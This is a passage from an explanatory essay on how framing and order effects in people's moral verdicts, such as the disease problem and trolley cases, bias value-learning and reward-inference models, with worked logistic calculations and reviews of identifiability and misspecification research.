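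A value learner should follow a change in someone's answers if it reflects better judgment, but not if it reflects boredom after hundreds of similar questions. We can't tell which from the answers alone. Keswani and colleagues found that models' prediction error rates were 5 to 16% higher for people whose answers and fitted decision rules were both unstable than for stable people.

### Who changes their answer

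Random changes are spread over many people. Across the six dilemmas, 46% of Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's participants never reversed a rating between the first two sessions, 33% did so once and 21% did so more often. If everyone had a 14% chance of reversing on each dilemma, about 40% would never reverse and another 40% would do so once. The actual distribution is slightly more uneven, which suggests modest differences between people. The kidney study found larger differences. Only 5 of its 52 participants chose consistently on all six repeated pairs, while a few split their choices almost evenly on a controversial pair.

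People also differ in how much framing affects them. In *Individual differences moderate effects in an Unusual Disease paradigm*, Wyszynski and Diederich (2022) measured risk attitudes and thinking styles on five scales and found that these differences influenced the size of the within-subject framing effect. Landy and colleagues found that people who changed their preferences most between tasks tended to score differently on Faith in Intuition, a measure of how much someone trusts their first impressions.

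In a conference poster, Lawson (2021) reports that numerate and reflective people were more consistent across frames. One measure of reflection was the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems whose obvious answers are wrong. The advantage was greater when people could easily see that the two frames matched, but it also appeared when people saw the frames on different days, so memory of the first answer is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's instructions to reflect did not measurably reduce framing effects, but a habit of reflection may do more than a brief instruction.

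Such traits predict random changes poorly. Among Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's participants, a score one standard deviation higher on the reflection test lowered the odds of a reversal by only 16%. A score one standard deviation higher for enjoying difficult thinking raised the odds by 18%, although the questionnaire for that trait was unreliable. Open-mindedness made no clear difference.

Equally susceptible people may also change their verdicts at different rates, because an equal push changes close verdicts more than lopsided ones. Lowering the log-odds of approval by 1.25 takes one person's chance of approving from 60% to 30%, which reverses their usual verdict, but takes another's only from 95% to 84%. An experimenter who counted reversals might call the first person susceptible and the second resistant.

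### How large each kind of error is

The repeated ratings allow a rough comparison of random and systematic error. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong report an average correlation of 0.66 between first and second ratings. If random errors are independent, about 66% of the variance in ratings comes from lasting differences between people and 34% from random error. The typical random error is then √0.34, or 0.58 standard deviations. Cohen's d is also measured in standard deviations, so this figure can be compared with systematic effects reported as d.

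The table applies this calculation to cases from the earlier experiments. Nobody has published a suitable repeat correlation for some of these cases, so the table uses random errors from other dilemmas. The random error for Switch comes from the shark and gas dilemmas, in which the agent also diverts a threat from five people to one.

| What changes | Typical random error | Shift between presentations (d) |
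|---|---|---|
| "Saved" or "die" in the disease problem | 0.58 (average of the six dilemmas) | About 1.1 among philosophers, 0.55 in the pooled studies |
| Judging Switch before or after another trolley case | 0.62 to 0.67 (shark and gas dilemmas) | 0.62 |
| Judging Push before or after Switch | 0.53 (measured for Push) | 0.18 |
| The moral adjective in the question | 0.58 (average of the six dilemmas) | 0.3 in two kinds of story, little or none elsewhere |

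Systematic and random error are both present, and their relative size varies by case. In the disease problem, the systematic shift is at least about as large as the random error in a single answer, and among philosophers it was about twice as large. The two are similar for Switch, while random error is clearly larger for Push and for changes of adjective. Random error is substantial for close kidney choices, but these studies can't measure systematic error from how the question was asked, because every session asked it the same way.

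The estimates of random error could be too high or too low. Remembering earlier answers makes people's repeated answers more alike, so the real random error may be larger than estimated. The correlation rose from 0.66 between the first two sessions to 0.74 between the second and third, perhaps because people had begun to remember the dilemmas, though they may also have settled into firmer views. But the calculation counts any real change of mind as random error, which makes the estimate too high.

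In one person's verdict on Push, the shift caused by order (0.18) is smaller than the typical random error (0.53). If a learner averages 100 independent ratings collected in the same order, the random error falls to 0.053 but the shift stays at 0.18, over three times as large.

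## Whether the shifts are errors at all

Psychologists can measure a shift in people's answers between two presentations of a case without knowing which answer is right. To call the shift an error, they must also claim that the conflicting answers cannot both be right. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about when that claim holds.

### The argument from conflicting verdicts

Sinnott-Armstrong (2008), in *Framing Moral Intuitions*, uses presentation effects to attack moral intuitionism, the view that some moral beliefs are justified without support from other beliefs. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, sets out his argument, in which "framing effects" include effects of order and wording:

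1. If our moral intuitions are unreliable in the circumstances in which we form them, and we ought to know this, they need confirmation by inference.
2. An intuition is unreliable wherever framing can sway it.
3. Framing sways people's moral intuitions in a wide range of situations.
4. We should be aware of this.
5. So in such situations, our moral intuitions need confirmation by inference.

The conclusion leaves open whether any particular intuition is false. It says only that the intuition can't stand on its own.

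Most of the dispute concerns the second premise. If two presentations are morally equivalent, the same verdict must be correct in both. Someone who would call diverting the trolley wrong in one and permissible in the other must be mistaken in one of them. McDonald and colleagues point out that we can know this without knowing which verdict is mistaken.

The argument also gives a minimum number of errors. Suppose that equal numbers of randomly assigned people judge a case in two equivalent presentations, and that shares p₁ and p₂ favour a certain option. Let s be the share of people for whom that option is the correct answer. If the same answer is correct for everyone, s is 0 or 1. If a correct answer is one that matches the person's own settled view, s can lie anywhere in between, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups. At least |p₁ − s| of the verdicts in the first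 group must be wrong, and at least |p₂ − s| in the second. Whatever s is, the average of these two amounts can't be smaller than

|p₁ − p₂| / 2

In the original disease problem, 72% chose the certain programme in the "saved" frame and 22% in the "die" frame, so at least 25% of all the verdicts were wrong. The formula does not show which frame produced the errors. If 72% of people actually favour the certain programme, the "saved" frame may have produced no errors, and the "die" frame had an error rate of at least 50%. If 22% favour it, the reverse is true. If 47% do, each frame had an error rate of at least 25%.

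The minimum share of wrong verdicts rises to 47% under the stronger assumption that one programme is correct for everybody, because an average of 47% chose the less popular programme. But two groups that each split 47 to 53 would give the same minimum without any framing effect, so this figure reflects disagreement between people.

The minimum error rate implied by a framing effect is half the gap between the shares of people who give the same answer under each framing. The gap can't exceed 100 percentage points, so this minimum can't exceed one half. Framing effects alone therefore can't show that people are wrong more often than right about a yes-or-no question. *Reliable but not home free?* (Andow, 2016) also makes this point.

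The calculation requires each person to have exactly one correct answer. The disease problem may not meet this condition, because both programmes save 200 people on average. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) note in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* that when two options have equal expected value, someone who is neutral about risk can rationally choose either one in either frame.

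### How many verdicts survive a new frame

Demaree-Cotton accepts the first premise but argues that intuitions can be subject to framing effects and still be reliable if the effects are weak enough. She says a frame determines a person's belief if changing only the frame would have led the person to form a belief inconsistent with it. Sinnott-Armstrong's argument works only if frames are likely to determine beliefs, and Demaree-Cotton uses published experiments to estimate how likely this is.

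In one study, by Haidt and Baron, a man lies about a defect in a car he is selling. When participants first read a version in which the buyer is a stranger, 88% rated the lie as worse when told to a friend. When they read about the friend first, 66% did. Demaree-Cotton takes the 22-point gap to mean that 22% of people would have answered differently in the other order and 78% would have answered the same. Across the significant effects in her survey, an average of 80% of answers would have stayed the same. Sinnott-Armstrong's example of an unjustified belief has a 45% probability of error, and Demaree-Cotton suggests that 80% is good enough for a belief to be justified until something counts against it. She also expects framing to matter less for everyday questions on which people have strong opinions.

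McDonald and colleagues object that a difference between groups does not measure the proportion of individuals who would change their verdict. The difference is only a lower bound on that proportion, so 80% is the maximum share of people who would keep their verdict, not an estimate of that share.

A second problem with the figure partly helps her. Andow notes that consistent answers can still be unreliable, since people can be wrong in both frames. But people who change their answer are wrong in only one of the two frames, so a gap of 20 points guarantees only that at least 10% of verdicts are wrong. The gap would have to be 90 points to guarantee a 45% error rate, and no order or framing experiment described so far comes close. Sinnott-Armstrong, however, offers 45% as a clear case of unreliability and declines to set an exact threshold. McDonald and colleagues add that the acceptable amount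 of error depends on what is at stake.

The average also depends on which studies Demaree-Cotton counted. She left out the disease problem because it asks people to choose a programme, not to judge it morally. By her method, only 50% of answers to that problem would stay the same when the framing changed. Her reason may be sound for a theory of moral intuition, but a value learner that infers values from choices can't ignore the largest framing effect on them.

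She also considers the worry that frames may combine. If three independent influences each had a 20% chance of changing a verdict, there would be a 49% chance that at least one did. Nobody had tested whether frames combine in this way, and she leaves the question open. McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019) argue in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, a reply to the philosopher Joshua May, that framing effects would be a problem for moral judgments even if they were small and affected only a minority.

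Andow is willing to grant that framing leaves most verdicts unchanged, but argues that it still matters because it changes how strongly people hold them. Suppose John and Jane both think that claiming benefits without legal entitlement is wrong and that the state should support people with certain disabilities. If John feels strongly only about the first and Jane only about the second, they will probably design different benefits systems. A frame that strengthens or weakens a conviction can therefore change someone's moral theory without reversing any of their verdicts.

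If a change of frame lowers approval of an act from 90% to 75%, most people still approve, but the log-odds fall from 2.2 to 1.1. A value learner that infers strength of preference from log-odds would halve its estimate of how much better the act is than the alternative.

### Whether two descriptions are equivalent

The argument from conflicting verdicts works only if the presentations are equivalent. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a survey of this research, notes that calling a factor morally irrelevant is itself part of a moral theory, although some factors seem irrelevant on a wide range of theories. In a harder case, Demaree-Cotton doubts that "you" and "Jim" are interchangeable in a dilemma, because respondents know much more about their own motives and abilities than about Jim's.

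David Mandel argued in 2014 that the shift in the disease problem may not be an error, because people may read "200 people will be saved" as at least 200 and "400 people will die" as at least 400. On that reading, the certain programme might save more than 200 people in the first frame and fewer than 200 in the second, so it would be sensible to prefer it only in the first. Mandel gave 147 people a similar problem about a war-torn region and then asked how they had understood the numbers. Of these, 64% answered "at least" and 30% answered "exactly". He found a framing effect among those who answered "at least" but none among those who answered "exactly".

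This result fits his account, but people chose how to read the numbers, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they read. Participants also reported their interpretation after choosing, so some may have picked the one that justified their choice. Adding the word "exactly" tests the account directly. Mandel predicted that this would eliminate the effect, but the effect still appeared in the replication on Data Colada.

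Schwitzgebel and Cushman offer two more reasons for doubt. First, the same wording had a different effect when a story came second. But someone who read the numbers as minimums might still want to match their previous choice, which would weaken the effect on the second story. The other reason seems stronger. Experts presumably knew that the numbers were exact, yet they showed effects as large as anyone else's. Schwitzgebel and Cushman accept that there may be other ways to interpret the effects as rational.

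A shift in judgment between two wordings may not be an error if the wordings give listeners different information. Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie point out that this can happen even when two descriptions are logically equivalent, meaning that each is true whenever the other is. A half-full cup is also half empty, but speakers are more likely to call it "half empty" if it used to be full, so listeners can infer something about the cup's history from the wording.

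A speaker's choice of words can also reveal an attitude. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, participants gave a research team a larger budget when they read that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than when they read that 20 had failed. Sher and McKenzie then asked people to describe a team's record to a manager. People were more likely to mention successes if they knew the team was strong than if they knew it was weak. So a listener who thinks better of a team described by its successes is responding sensibly to how people talk.

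This explanation works well for descriptions of a single thing, but less well for the disease problem. Both programmes there appear in the same frame, so the frame would have to carry information that favours one of them. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, who defend the general approach, acknowledge that nobody has established that it does. They also doubt Mandel's explanation, because framing effects appear with monetary gambles, where people are unlikely to read a sure gain as a minimum.

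In a study by Anton Kühberger, the framing effect disappeared when the certain option was fully described, as saving 200 people and not saving 400. This may mean that the usual wording is ambiguous. But the full description mentions both those saved and those who die, so it would also remove the effect if each partial description had pushed people toward one option.

Others think the frames bring out different moral reasons. Żuradzki argues in *Rational framing effects and morally valid reasons* that such reasons may explain the shifts even in the disease problem. McDonald and colleagues reply that critics have to establish all such objections case by case, and that framing effects still reveal unreliability wherever the frames really are equivalent.

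A sensible response to a frame may still mislead a value learner. Doctors who mention survival instead of mortality may be signalling that they recommend a treatment. Participants in an experiment may reasonably read the same signal into the wording, because they do not know that the experimenter chose it at random and so recommended nothing. A learner with access to that information should not treat the resulting shift as evidence about what the participants value.

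### Whether an earlier case teaches something

The equivalent objection to order effects is that people learn from the first case. Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood distinguish updating effects, which researchers measure after each case, from genuine ordering effects, which they measure only after people have seen all the cases. Most philosophical studies of order measure judgments after each case, so they may have recorded learning. Horne and Livengood add that order can be evidence, because a smile followed by a frown means something different from a frown followed by a smile. Perceptual judgments also show order effects, and few people would reject perception for that reason.

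Schwitzgebel replies that experts are unlikely to have learned anything from a brief questionnaire that would justify a new verdict on cases they already knew. He agrees that order effects don't discredit every source of knowledge, and says that the size and frequency of the effects matter.

The learning explanation can also be tested. A Bayesian judge who learns the same facts in a different order ends up with the same beliefs, because the order in which factors are multiplied doesn't change the product. People who have seen both Switch and Push should therefore agree, on average, whichever they saw first. Lombrozo's experiment comes close to this test, since her participants read both cases before rating either, and the order effect remained. They could not have learned new facts about the second case from the first, though they may have learned something by giving a verdict. A better test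 would let people revise their first verdict after judging the second case. If they learned something from the second case, the gap between the two groups should close.

Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar propose a more specific kind of learning, called consistency reasoning. It begins when someone gives different verdicts on two cases that seem alike in every morally relevant respect. The person must then accept the inconsistency or revise the less tenable verdict. They say this naturally explains order effects in trolley experiments. Someone who has rejected the push sees no morally relevant difference between pushing and diverting the trolley in Switch, so they become less willing to divert it.

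Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, reject this use of the evidence. Kumar and Campbell cite three papers, none of which set out to study consistency reasoning. The shifts have other possible explanations, including that people transfer causal structure from one case to the next, or that they update their beliefs asymmetrically in response to new evidence. Rehren and Blunden also argue that the effects are small. In the 2012 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, seeing a case like Push first changed the average rating of cases like Switch by only half a point on a seven-point scale. This objection is weaker than the others because the change for Switch was a full point in the 2015 study. Rehren and Blunden also know of no research that has followed people over time to see whether changes from consistency reasoning last.

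If the shifts reflect learning, they should last after the questionnaire ends. Horne and Livengood themselves doubt that judging a pair of dilemmas has a lasting effect on philosophers' beliefs, and Schwitzgebel agrees. If they are right, the shift looks more like a temporary influence than learning.

Consistency reasoning doesn't always improve moral views, because people can make two verdicts agree by changing the one that was right. Kumar and Campbell expect moral improvement only when people have accurate beliefs about the world and can reason well together. Participants in a trolley experiment get no new facts and usually answer alone. So even if their verdicts shift because they are trying to be consistent, there is little reason to think the second verdict is better.

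### Error without moral facts

A moral verdict can be an error even if, as some philosophers hold, there are no moral facts for it to get wrong. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* sets most metaethical questions aside and calls judgments unreliable when they track factors that seem morally irrelevant on reflection. Similarly, a verdict can be an error if it departs from the judge's settled view, meaning the one they would hold across presentations after seeing them together and considering whether the differences matter. This standard doesn't require different judges to agree. The minimum error rate |p₁ − p₂|/2 still applies, with s as the share of people whose settled view favours the option.

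Daniel Kahneman came to accept a similar standard. He proposed that decision makers should consider two problems and then judge for themselves whether the differences justify different choices. He and Tversky reported, without giving figures, that people who had answered inconsistently still wanted to be consistent. McKenzie and colleagues cite a 1993 study by Deborah Frisch of people whose answers to the disease problem had changed with the frame. In one experiment, 69% of them said they should have treated the two versions alike, and in another, 47% said so.

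McKenzie and colleagues also describe their own unpublished experiment with a slightly modified disease problem. Participants answered both versions, and about 20% changed their choice. They then saw the versions side by side and rated how reasonable it was to answer them differently, from −3 to 3. The average was 1.3 among people who had shown a framing effect and 0.1 among the others, and reading arguments for and against consistency hardly changed the ratings. These figures exclude nearly half of the participants, who failed a comprehension question. People who had changed their choice may also have been defending the change. Even so, people seem to differ in whether they regard their own shift as an error.

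Some people may also have no settled view to depart from. McKenzie and colleagues argue that rational preferences can be incomplete. Someone might value a hat at somewhere between 10 and 20 dollars, so that neither buying it for 15 nor declining would be a mistake. This differs from indifference, which a small improvement to one option would end. If the certain programme saved 205 people instead of 200, someone who had been exactly indifferent would choose it in both frames, but someone with no ranking might still choose either programme, depending on the frame.

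If everyone whose answer depends on the frame has no ranking of the two options, neither answer is wrong for them, and the minimum error rate in the disease problem falls from 25% to zero. A learner that saw only one frame would still wrongly infer that the public has a clear preference about risk, when many people have none. A single number v can't represent the absence of a ranking.

Another difficulty with the standard is that people have to see the presentations in some order, which may influence the view they settle on. Asking them again on another day, with the order reversed, would show whether they reach the same view.

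### What the learner should do with the shift

If the shift is an error, the learner should discount it. It can add a presentation term b to the log-odds, making them βv + b, and keep v the same in every presentation. After fitting the model, it would use v and ignore b.

If the frame changed what people believed about the outcomes, the learner should model that change in belief. Suppose readers of the "saved" version expect the certain programme to save 250 people, while readers of the "die" version expect 450 deaths and 150 survivors. The gamble saves 200 on average, so people who only want to save the most lives on average would choose the certain programme in the first version and the gamble in the second. A learner that assumed exactly 200 survivors in both versions would wrongly infer that people avoid risk in the first and seek it in the second. Asking participants how many survivors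 they expected would help the learner separate their beliefs from their values.

If people learn from earlier cases, their later verdicts are better evidence than their earlier ones. In Wiegmann and colleagues' five-case experiment, most people approved of diverting the trolley when the Switch case came first and disapproved when it came last. A value-learning system that treats this shift as contamination should rely on the people who saw Switch first, while one that treats it as learning should rely on those who saw it last. Averaging the two orders is wrong on either reading, because it gives equal weight to verdicts the system should trust and verdicts it should discount.

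Discounting the shift is better supported in trolley cases, since nobody has shown that people learn anything from the first case that would justify changing their verdict on the second. In the disease problem, the effect persists when the wording is precise, so it can't be due entirely to people reading the numbers differently. The case for discounting it is still less clear, because some people may have no settled view for a learner to recover. A designer could identify these people by showing respondents both versions together and offering "no settled view" as an answer.

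## What a naive learner infers, and how far corrections help

Suppose a value learner's designers regard the shift in judgments between two frames as an error and want to remove it. A learner that ignores the frame mistakes the frame's effect for value. The two-option Boltzmann model shows how large this mistake is, which corrections can recover the value, and what assumptions they require.

### Verdicts from a single frame

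In the disease problem, let v be the value of the risky programme minus the value of the certain one. Let f stand for the frame, with f = +1 for "die" and f = −1 for "saved". If the frame pushes answers by an amount b, the log-odds of choosing the risky programme are

log-odds = βv + bf

A naive learner leaves out bf. Suppose that everyone reads the "die" version, so that the log-odds are βv + b, and let p be the resulting probability of a risky answer. The learner tries out different values u for βv and keeps the one that makes the verdicts most probable. With many verdicts, the average log-likelihood per verdict is close to

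L(u) = p·ln σ(u) + (1 − p)·ln(1 − σ(u))

The slope of this curve is p − σ(u), which is zero at the best fit, so σ(u) = p and u = βv + b. The learner has added the whole push to the value, and its model still reproduces the share of risky answers exactly.

More verdicts narrow the learner's 95% interval but leave the bias at b. After n verdicts, the interval extends about 1.96/√(np(1 − p)) on either side of the estimate.

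In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's survey of philosophers, 79% chose the risky programme under the "die" wording and 32% under "saved". The log-odds are 1.32 and −0.75, so the sign of the learned value depends on the frame. With 1,000 "die" verdicts, the 95% interval would run from about 1.17 to 1.48, narrowing to between 1.31 and 1.34 with 100,000.

The learner also quickly abandons better hypotheses. Suppose the true value is 0.29, halfway between the values for the two frames, and the learner initially assigns equal probability to 0.29 and 1.32. After 100 verdicts under the "die" frame that split 79 to 21, it favours 1.32 by about 40,000 to 1.

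These calculations treat the share of a group that gives an answer as the probability that a single judge would give it. If 47% of the group follow the frame and the rest never change their answer, the learner's conclusion describes how the group splits, not how strongly anyone prefers either programme. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that when judges differ, comparisons between two options aren't enough to learn how preferences are distributed among them. The judges have to rank three or more options.

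### Verdicts from both frames

The obvious remedy is counterbalancing, in which half of the respondents read each version. Overall, 55.5% then choose the gamble, and a naive learner infers βv = 0.22, the log-odds of 55.5%. A learner that also fits the presentation term b solves βv + b = 1.32 and βv − b = −0.75, which give βv = 0.29 and b = 1.04.

The pooled estimate is lower because the logistic curve flattens towards its ends, so averaging the probabilities before taking log-odds moves the result towards zero. This does not change which option ranks higher, but it makes values look closer together than they are.

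Fitting b barely reduces precision here. With 500 verdicts per frame, the 95% interval for βv runs from 0.14 to 0.43, about as wide as the interval from 1,000 verdicts in one frame. Fitting b also works when the frames are unbalanced. If 80% of the verdicts came from the "die" version, a naive learner would estimate 0.83, while a learner that fits b would still get 0.29. But fitting b requires a record of which frame each respondent read, and many data sets don't include one.

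| Verdicts | How the learner treats the frame | Inferred βv |
|---|---|---|
| "Die" only | Ignores it | 1.32 |
| "Saved" only | Ignores it | −0.75 |
| Half from each | Ignores it | 0.22 |
| 80% "die", 20% "saved" | Ignores it | 0.83 |
| Any mix of both | Fits b, assuming equal and opposite pushes | 0.29 |
| Any mix of both | Fits b, assuming that "saved" is neutral | −0.75 |
| Any mix of both | Fits b, assuming that "die" is neutral | 1.32 |

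The last three rows fit the data equally well and differ only in how f is coded. Coding "saved" as 0 and "die" as 1, for instance, treats the "saved" answers as true and attributes the whole difference of 2.08 to the "die" frame. The estimate of 0.29, like the midpoint from counterbalancing, is right only if the two frames shift answers by equal amounts in opposite directions.

That assumption fails for the trolley cases in the same survey. On the seven-point scale of badness, Push averaged 5.2 and Switch 3.2 when Switch came first, a gap of 2.0. When Push came first, the averages were 5.5 and 4.2, a gap of 1.3. (These gaps are approximate, because the averages for Switch also include people who judged it alongside Drop.) Counterbalancing averages the two orders and gives a gap of 1.65. But the gap between the verdicts people gave before seeing any other case is 5.5 − 3.2, or 2.3.

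The counterbalanced figure is lower than 2.3 because whichever case came second moved towards the other, so the gap shrank in both orders. With f = +1 when Switch comes first, the results fit

gap = 2.3 − 0.65 + 0.35f

Counterbalancing cancels the last term but leaves the 0.65, which is common to both orders. The researchers could detect it only because they could compare first verdicts across groups. Someone who had only the difference between each person's two verdicts would have no reason to suspect it. Whether to remove it depends on whether judging the first case distorts the second verdict or informs it.

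### A push common to every presentation

The general form of the problem needs one more term, c, for a push that is present however the case is presented:

log-odds = βv + bf + c

A learner can find b by varying f. But no number of verdicts will let it separate βv from c, because adding any number to βv and subtracting the same number from c leaves every answer probability unchanged.

How much this matters depends on what people are pushed toward. Suppose the form of a yes/no question makes people more likely to call any act wrong, by the same amount c for every act. A learner would still rank the acts correctly, because c cancels when it compares two acts, but it would misplace the line between wrong and permissible. In a survey where people choose between two patients, a tendency to pick the one at the top of the screen cancels if the researchers swap the patients' positions.

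A push towards a morally relevant feature is worse, because a learner can't distinguish it from respondents caring about that feature. In Landy and colleagues' study, for instance, the log-odds of favouring the killing that saved more lives were 2.0 higher in a matching task than in a choice task. Counterbalancing the order, frame and position of the options would not remove this effect, because every respondent does the same task.

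### How many verdicts the learner really has

Giving each respondent a separately randomised frame has a further benefit. Suppose instead that researchers toss a coin once and give the same frame to everyone in a survey. The answers are then correlated, because they share the result of the toss. If m answers each have variance s² and any two have correlation ρ, their average has variance s²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]/m, whereas independent answers would have an average with variance s²/m. So n verdicts collected in groups of m are worth only

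effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent verdicts. The philosophers' figures imply a value for ρ. The probability of a risky answer is 0.235 above or below its average of 0.555, depending on the toss, so two respondents in the same survey have a covariance of 0.235², or 0.055. A single verdict has a variance of 0.555 × 0.445, or 0.247. Dividing the first by the second gives ρ = 0.22.

A survey of 1,000 people who all read the same randomly chosen frame therefore provides as much information as about 4.5 independent verdicts. Ten surveys of 100 people, with a separate coin toss choosing the frame for each survey, provide as much as about 43. If a separate toss chooses the frame for each respondent, all 1,000 verdicts count as independent.

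Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply the same formula to the paid annotators whose comparisons train language models. They suggest that distressing material and poor working conditions may shift the preferences of people who work together. With 1,000 annotators in groups of 200 and a within-group correlation of 0.1, the effective number of independent annotators is about 48. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured the correlation among such annotators, and the shift is still a hypothesis.

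Correlation between annotators' answers makes their average less precise, while bias shifts the average whether or not the answers are correlated. If a coin toss chose each survey's frame, a learner that used the effective number of independent answers would be suitably uncertain. But if every survey used the "die" frame, answers would not vary together from one survey to the next, so the estimated correlation could be zero and the formula would not reveal the bias.

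### Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from biases

Even a more flexible learner can't work out the common push without further assumptions, however many verdicts and cases it is given. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents what the person values, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases. The learner sees only the behaviour and has to infer both parts from it.

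They give the learner every advantage by supposing that it already knows what the person would do in every situation. Even then, every reward function is compatible with the behaviour, because some planner turns it into exactly that behaviour. Three of the possible splits are especially simple:

- The person values nothing and follows a fixed rule.
- The person values doing exactly what they do, and is perfectly rational.
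- The person disvalues exactly what they do, and is perfectly anti-rational, always choosing the worst option.

In the disease problem, the second split describes someone who really values gambling when the text mentions deaths and playing safe when it mentions survivors, so it leaves no framing effect to correct.

Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, is the standard way to rule out odd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. The three odd splits need little more than a description of the behaviour. A sensible account must describe the person's values and hundreds of biases, so they argue it will be longer. Reversing both the values and the planner in the sensible account gives another account of about the same length, with the opposite values. This part of the argument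 is less rigorous than the first, because program length depends on the programming language and they assume a "reasonable" one.

In the Boltzmann model, changing the signs of both β and v leaves σ(βv) unchanged, so a judge who tends towards better acts is indistinguishable from one with opposite values who tends towards worse acts. Designers rule out the second judge by requiring β to be positive. They have no evidence for this from the verdicts, but assume that people do better than chance by their own values. Hardly anyone would object to that assumption.

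Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions. A presentation term needs one too, namely that the two frames describe morally equivalent choices. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people often agree about when somebody is being irrational, which suggests that people share many of these assumptions. So correction may still work despite the theorem, but how well it works depends on the assumption behind it, and more verdicts can't replace that assumption.

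Researchers have also tried to learn biases from data instead of specifying them. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews this work. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the biases and the values in separate steps, and reported serious practical difficulties.

### How much damage a wrong model does

Every model of human judgment is wrong to some extent, so it matters how easily small errors in the model cause large errors in the values inferred with it. Studies in 2021 and 2022 examined this mostly with simulated people, because researchers can't check an inference about a real person's values against the truth.

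Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness and over-optimism. Each simulated person acted in a small artificial environment according to one of 64 possible reward functions, and a learner tried to infer which one from their behaviour. When the learner treated their biases as random noise, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they don't look far enough ahead to notice a large one, and the learner infers that the distant reward can't be much better.

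Knowing the type of bias helped the learner a lot, often even when it had the wrong strength for the bias. Surprisingly, most of the biases could make behaviour more informative than perfect rationality, as long as the learner modelled them correctly. Presentation effects can do something similar. If βv = 3, about 95% of judges give the same verdict, and each extra verdict adds little information about the size of v. A known push of −2 would lower agreement to 73% and make each verdict over four times as informative, because the information about βv is proportional to p(1 − p). But the learner would have to know the size of the push from another source. Chan and colleagues gave their learner the bias, whereas c is unknown by definition.

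Ghosal and colleagues estimated β, a measure of how reliable a person's choices are, by asking people to act on reward functions that the researchers had chosen. Because the researchers knew the right answers, they could use each person's mistakes to estimate that person's reliability. The fitted β compensated for some simulated biases but not others. Overestimating β did much more harm than underestimating it. When a person makes a mistake, the probability of that mistake under their true values falls exponentially as the assumed β rises, so a learner that assumes too much reliability soon rejects those values.

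A shared push can cause this overestimate. Suppose the true β is 1, and researchers who know that the true value in the disease problem is v = 0.29 estimate β from "die" verdicts. The best-fitting β would be 1.32/0.29, or 4.6, so the judges would seem more than four times as reliable as they are, because the frame pushed their verdicts toward the correct answer. On "saved" verdicts, the best-fitting β would be negative. A learner that requires β to be at least zero would set it to zero and ignore the verdicts, which is safer than trusting them but wastes the data.

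Laidlaw and Dragan proposed a way for a learner to handle consistent mistakes like those of their commuter. Their model treats a person as choosing a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation, with better policies exponentially more probable. A learner with this model infers a habit from the commuter's first four days and predicts the same route on the fifth. In Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook together, the model predicted people's moves far better than the usual Boltzmann model and about as well as a model trained on much more human data.

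In these experiments the learner knew the goal and predicted the behaviour, whereas a value learner has to infer the goal from the behaviour. The model might help with a judge who is always harsh, since it would treat that judge's many verdicts as signs of one habit. It helps less with a habit that everyone shares. If the learner treats each person's policy as a separate draw, it will still count a thousand people who all gamble under the "die" frame as a thousand pieces of evidence that gambling is better.

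The most optimistic result from this period is a theorem by Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They first show that, for any set of observed actions on a continuous scale, some pattern of human bias differs very little from the learner's model yet causes an enormous error in the inferred values. But the bias has to be tailored to exactly the actions in the data, which is unlikely in practice.

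They then showed that the error is limited under two conditions. There must be a single reward function that best fits the data under the true model of the person. The models must also be strongly log-concave, which means roughly that the log-likelihood of each action curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount as the values change. The expected squared error in the values is then at most

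(2/c′) × D

where c′ is the minimum curvature and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's real answer probabilities and the model's, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Halving the error in the model halves the limit. In tests with simulated biases and with human players of a lunar-landing game, small model errors did not produce large errors in the inferred reward.

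The two-option model meets both conditions if we restrict the possible values to a finite range, so the theorem applies to the disease problem. Suppose again that the true value of βv is 0.29, and allow values between −1.33 and 1.33. The divergence under the "die" frame is 0.107 and the minimum curvature is 0.078, so the typical error can be at most about 1.65, and the actual error is 1.04. The theorem offers little reassurance here because this framing effect is not a small error in the model. The theorem is more relevant to changes of adjective.

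Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to the theorem's conditions because in most real problems many reward functions fit the data equally well. They also reject squared distance as a measure of error, because two reward functions can be numerically close and still rank all courses of action in opposite orders. Using a measure based on rankings, they prove that no continuous model of behaviour, including the Boltzmann model, guarantees accurate inference if people's behaviour departs from the model, however slightly.

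A judge with v = 0.01 and another with v = −0.01 give almost identical answers but prefer different options, so even a tiny push can make a learner confuse them. The two results are therefore compatible for moral verdicts. A small push barely distorts estimates of how much better one act is than another, but it can reverse the ranking of acts that are nearly equal. Many disputed moral questions may be close in this sense, at least for a learner that treats an evenly divided public as a single judge.

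Skalse and Abate note that a wrong β in the Boltzmann model never changes the ranking if the rest of the model is right. An earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), found the Boltzmann model substantially more robust to misspecification than the assumption that people always choose the best option, which tolerates none.

### Biased labels in the training of language models

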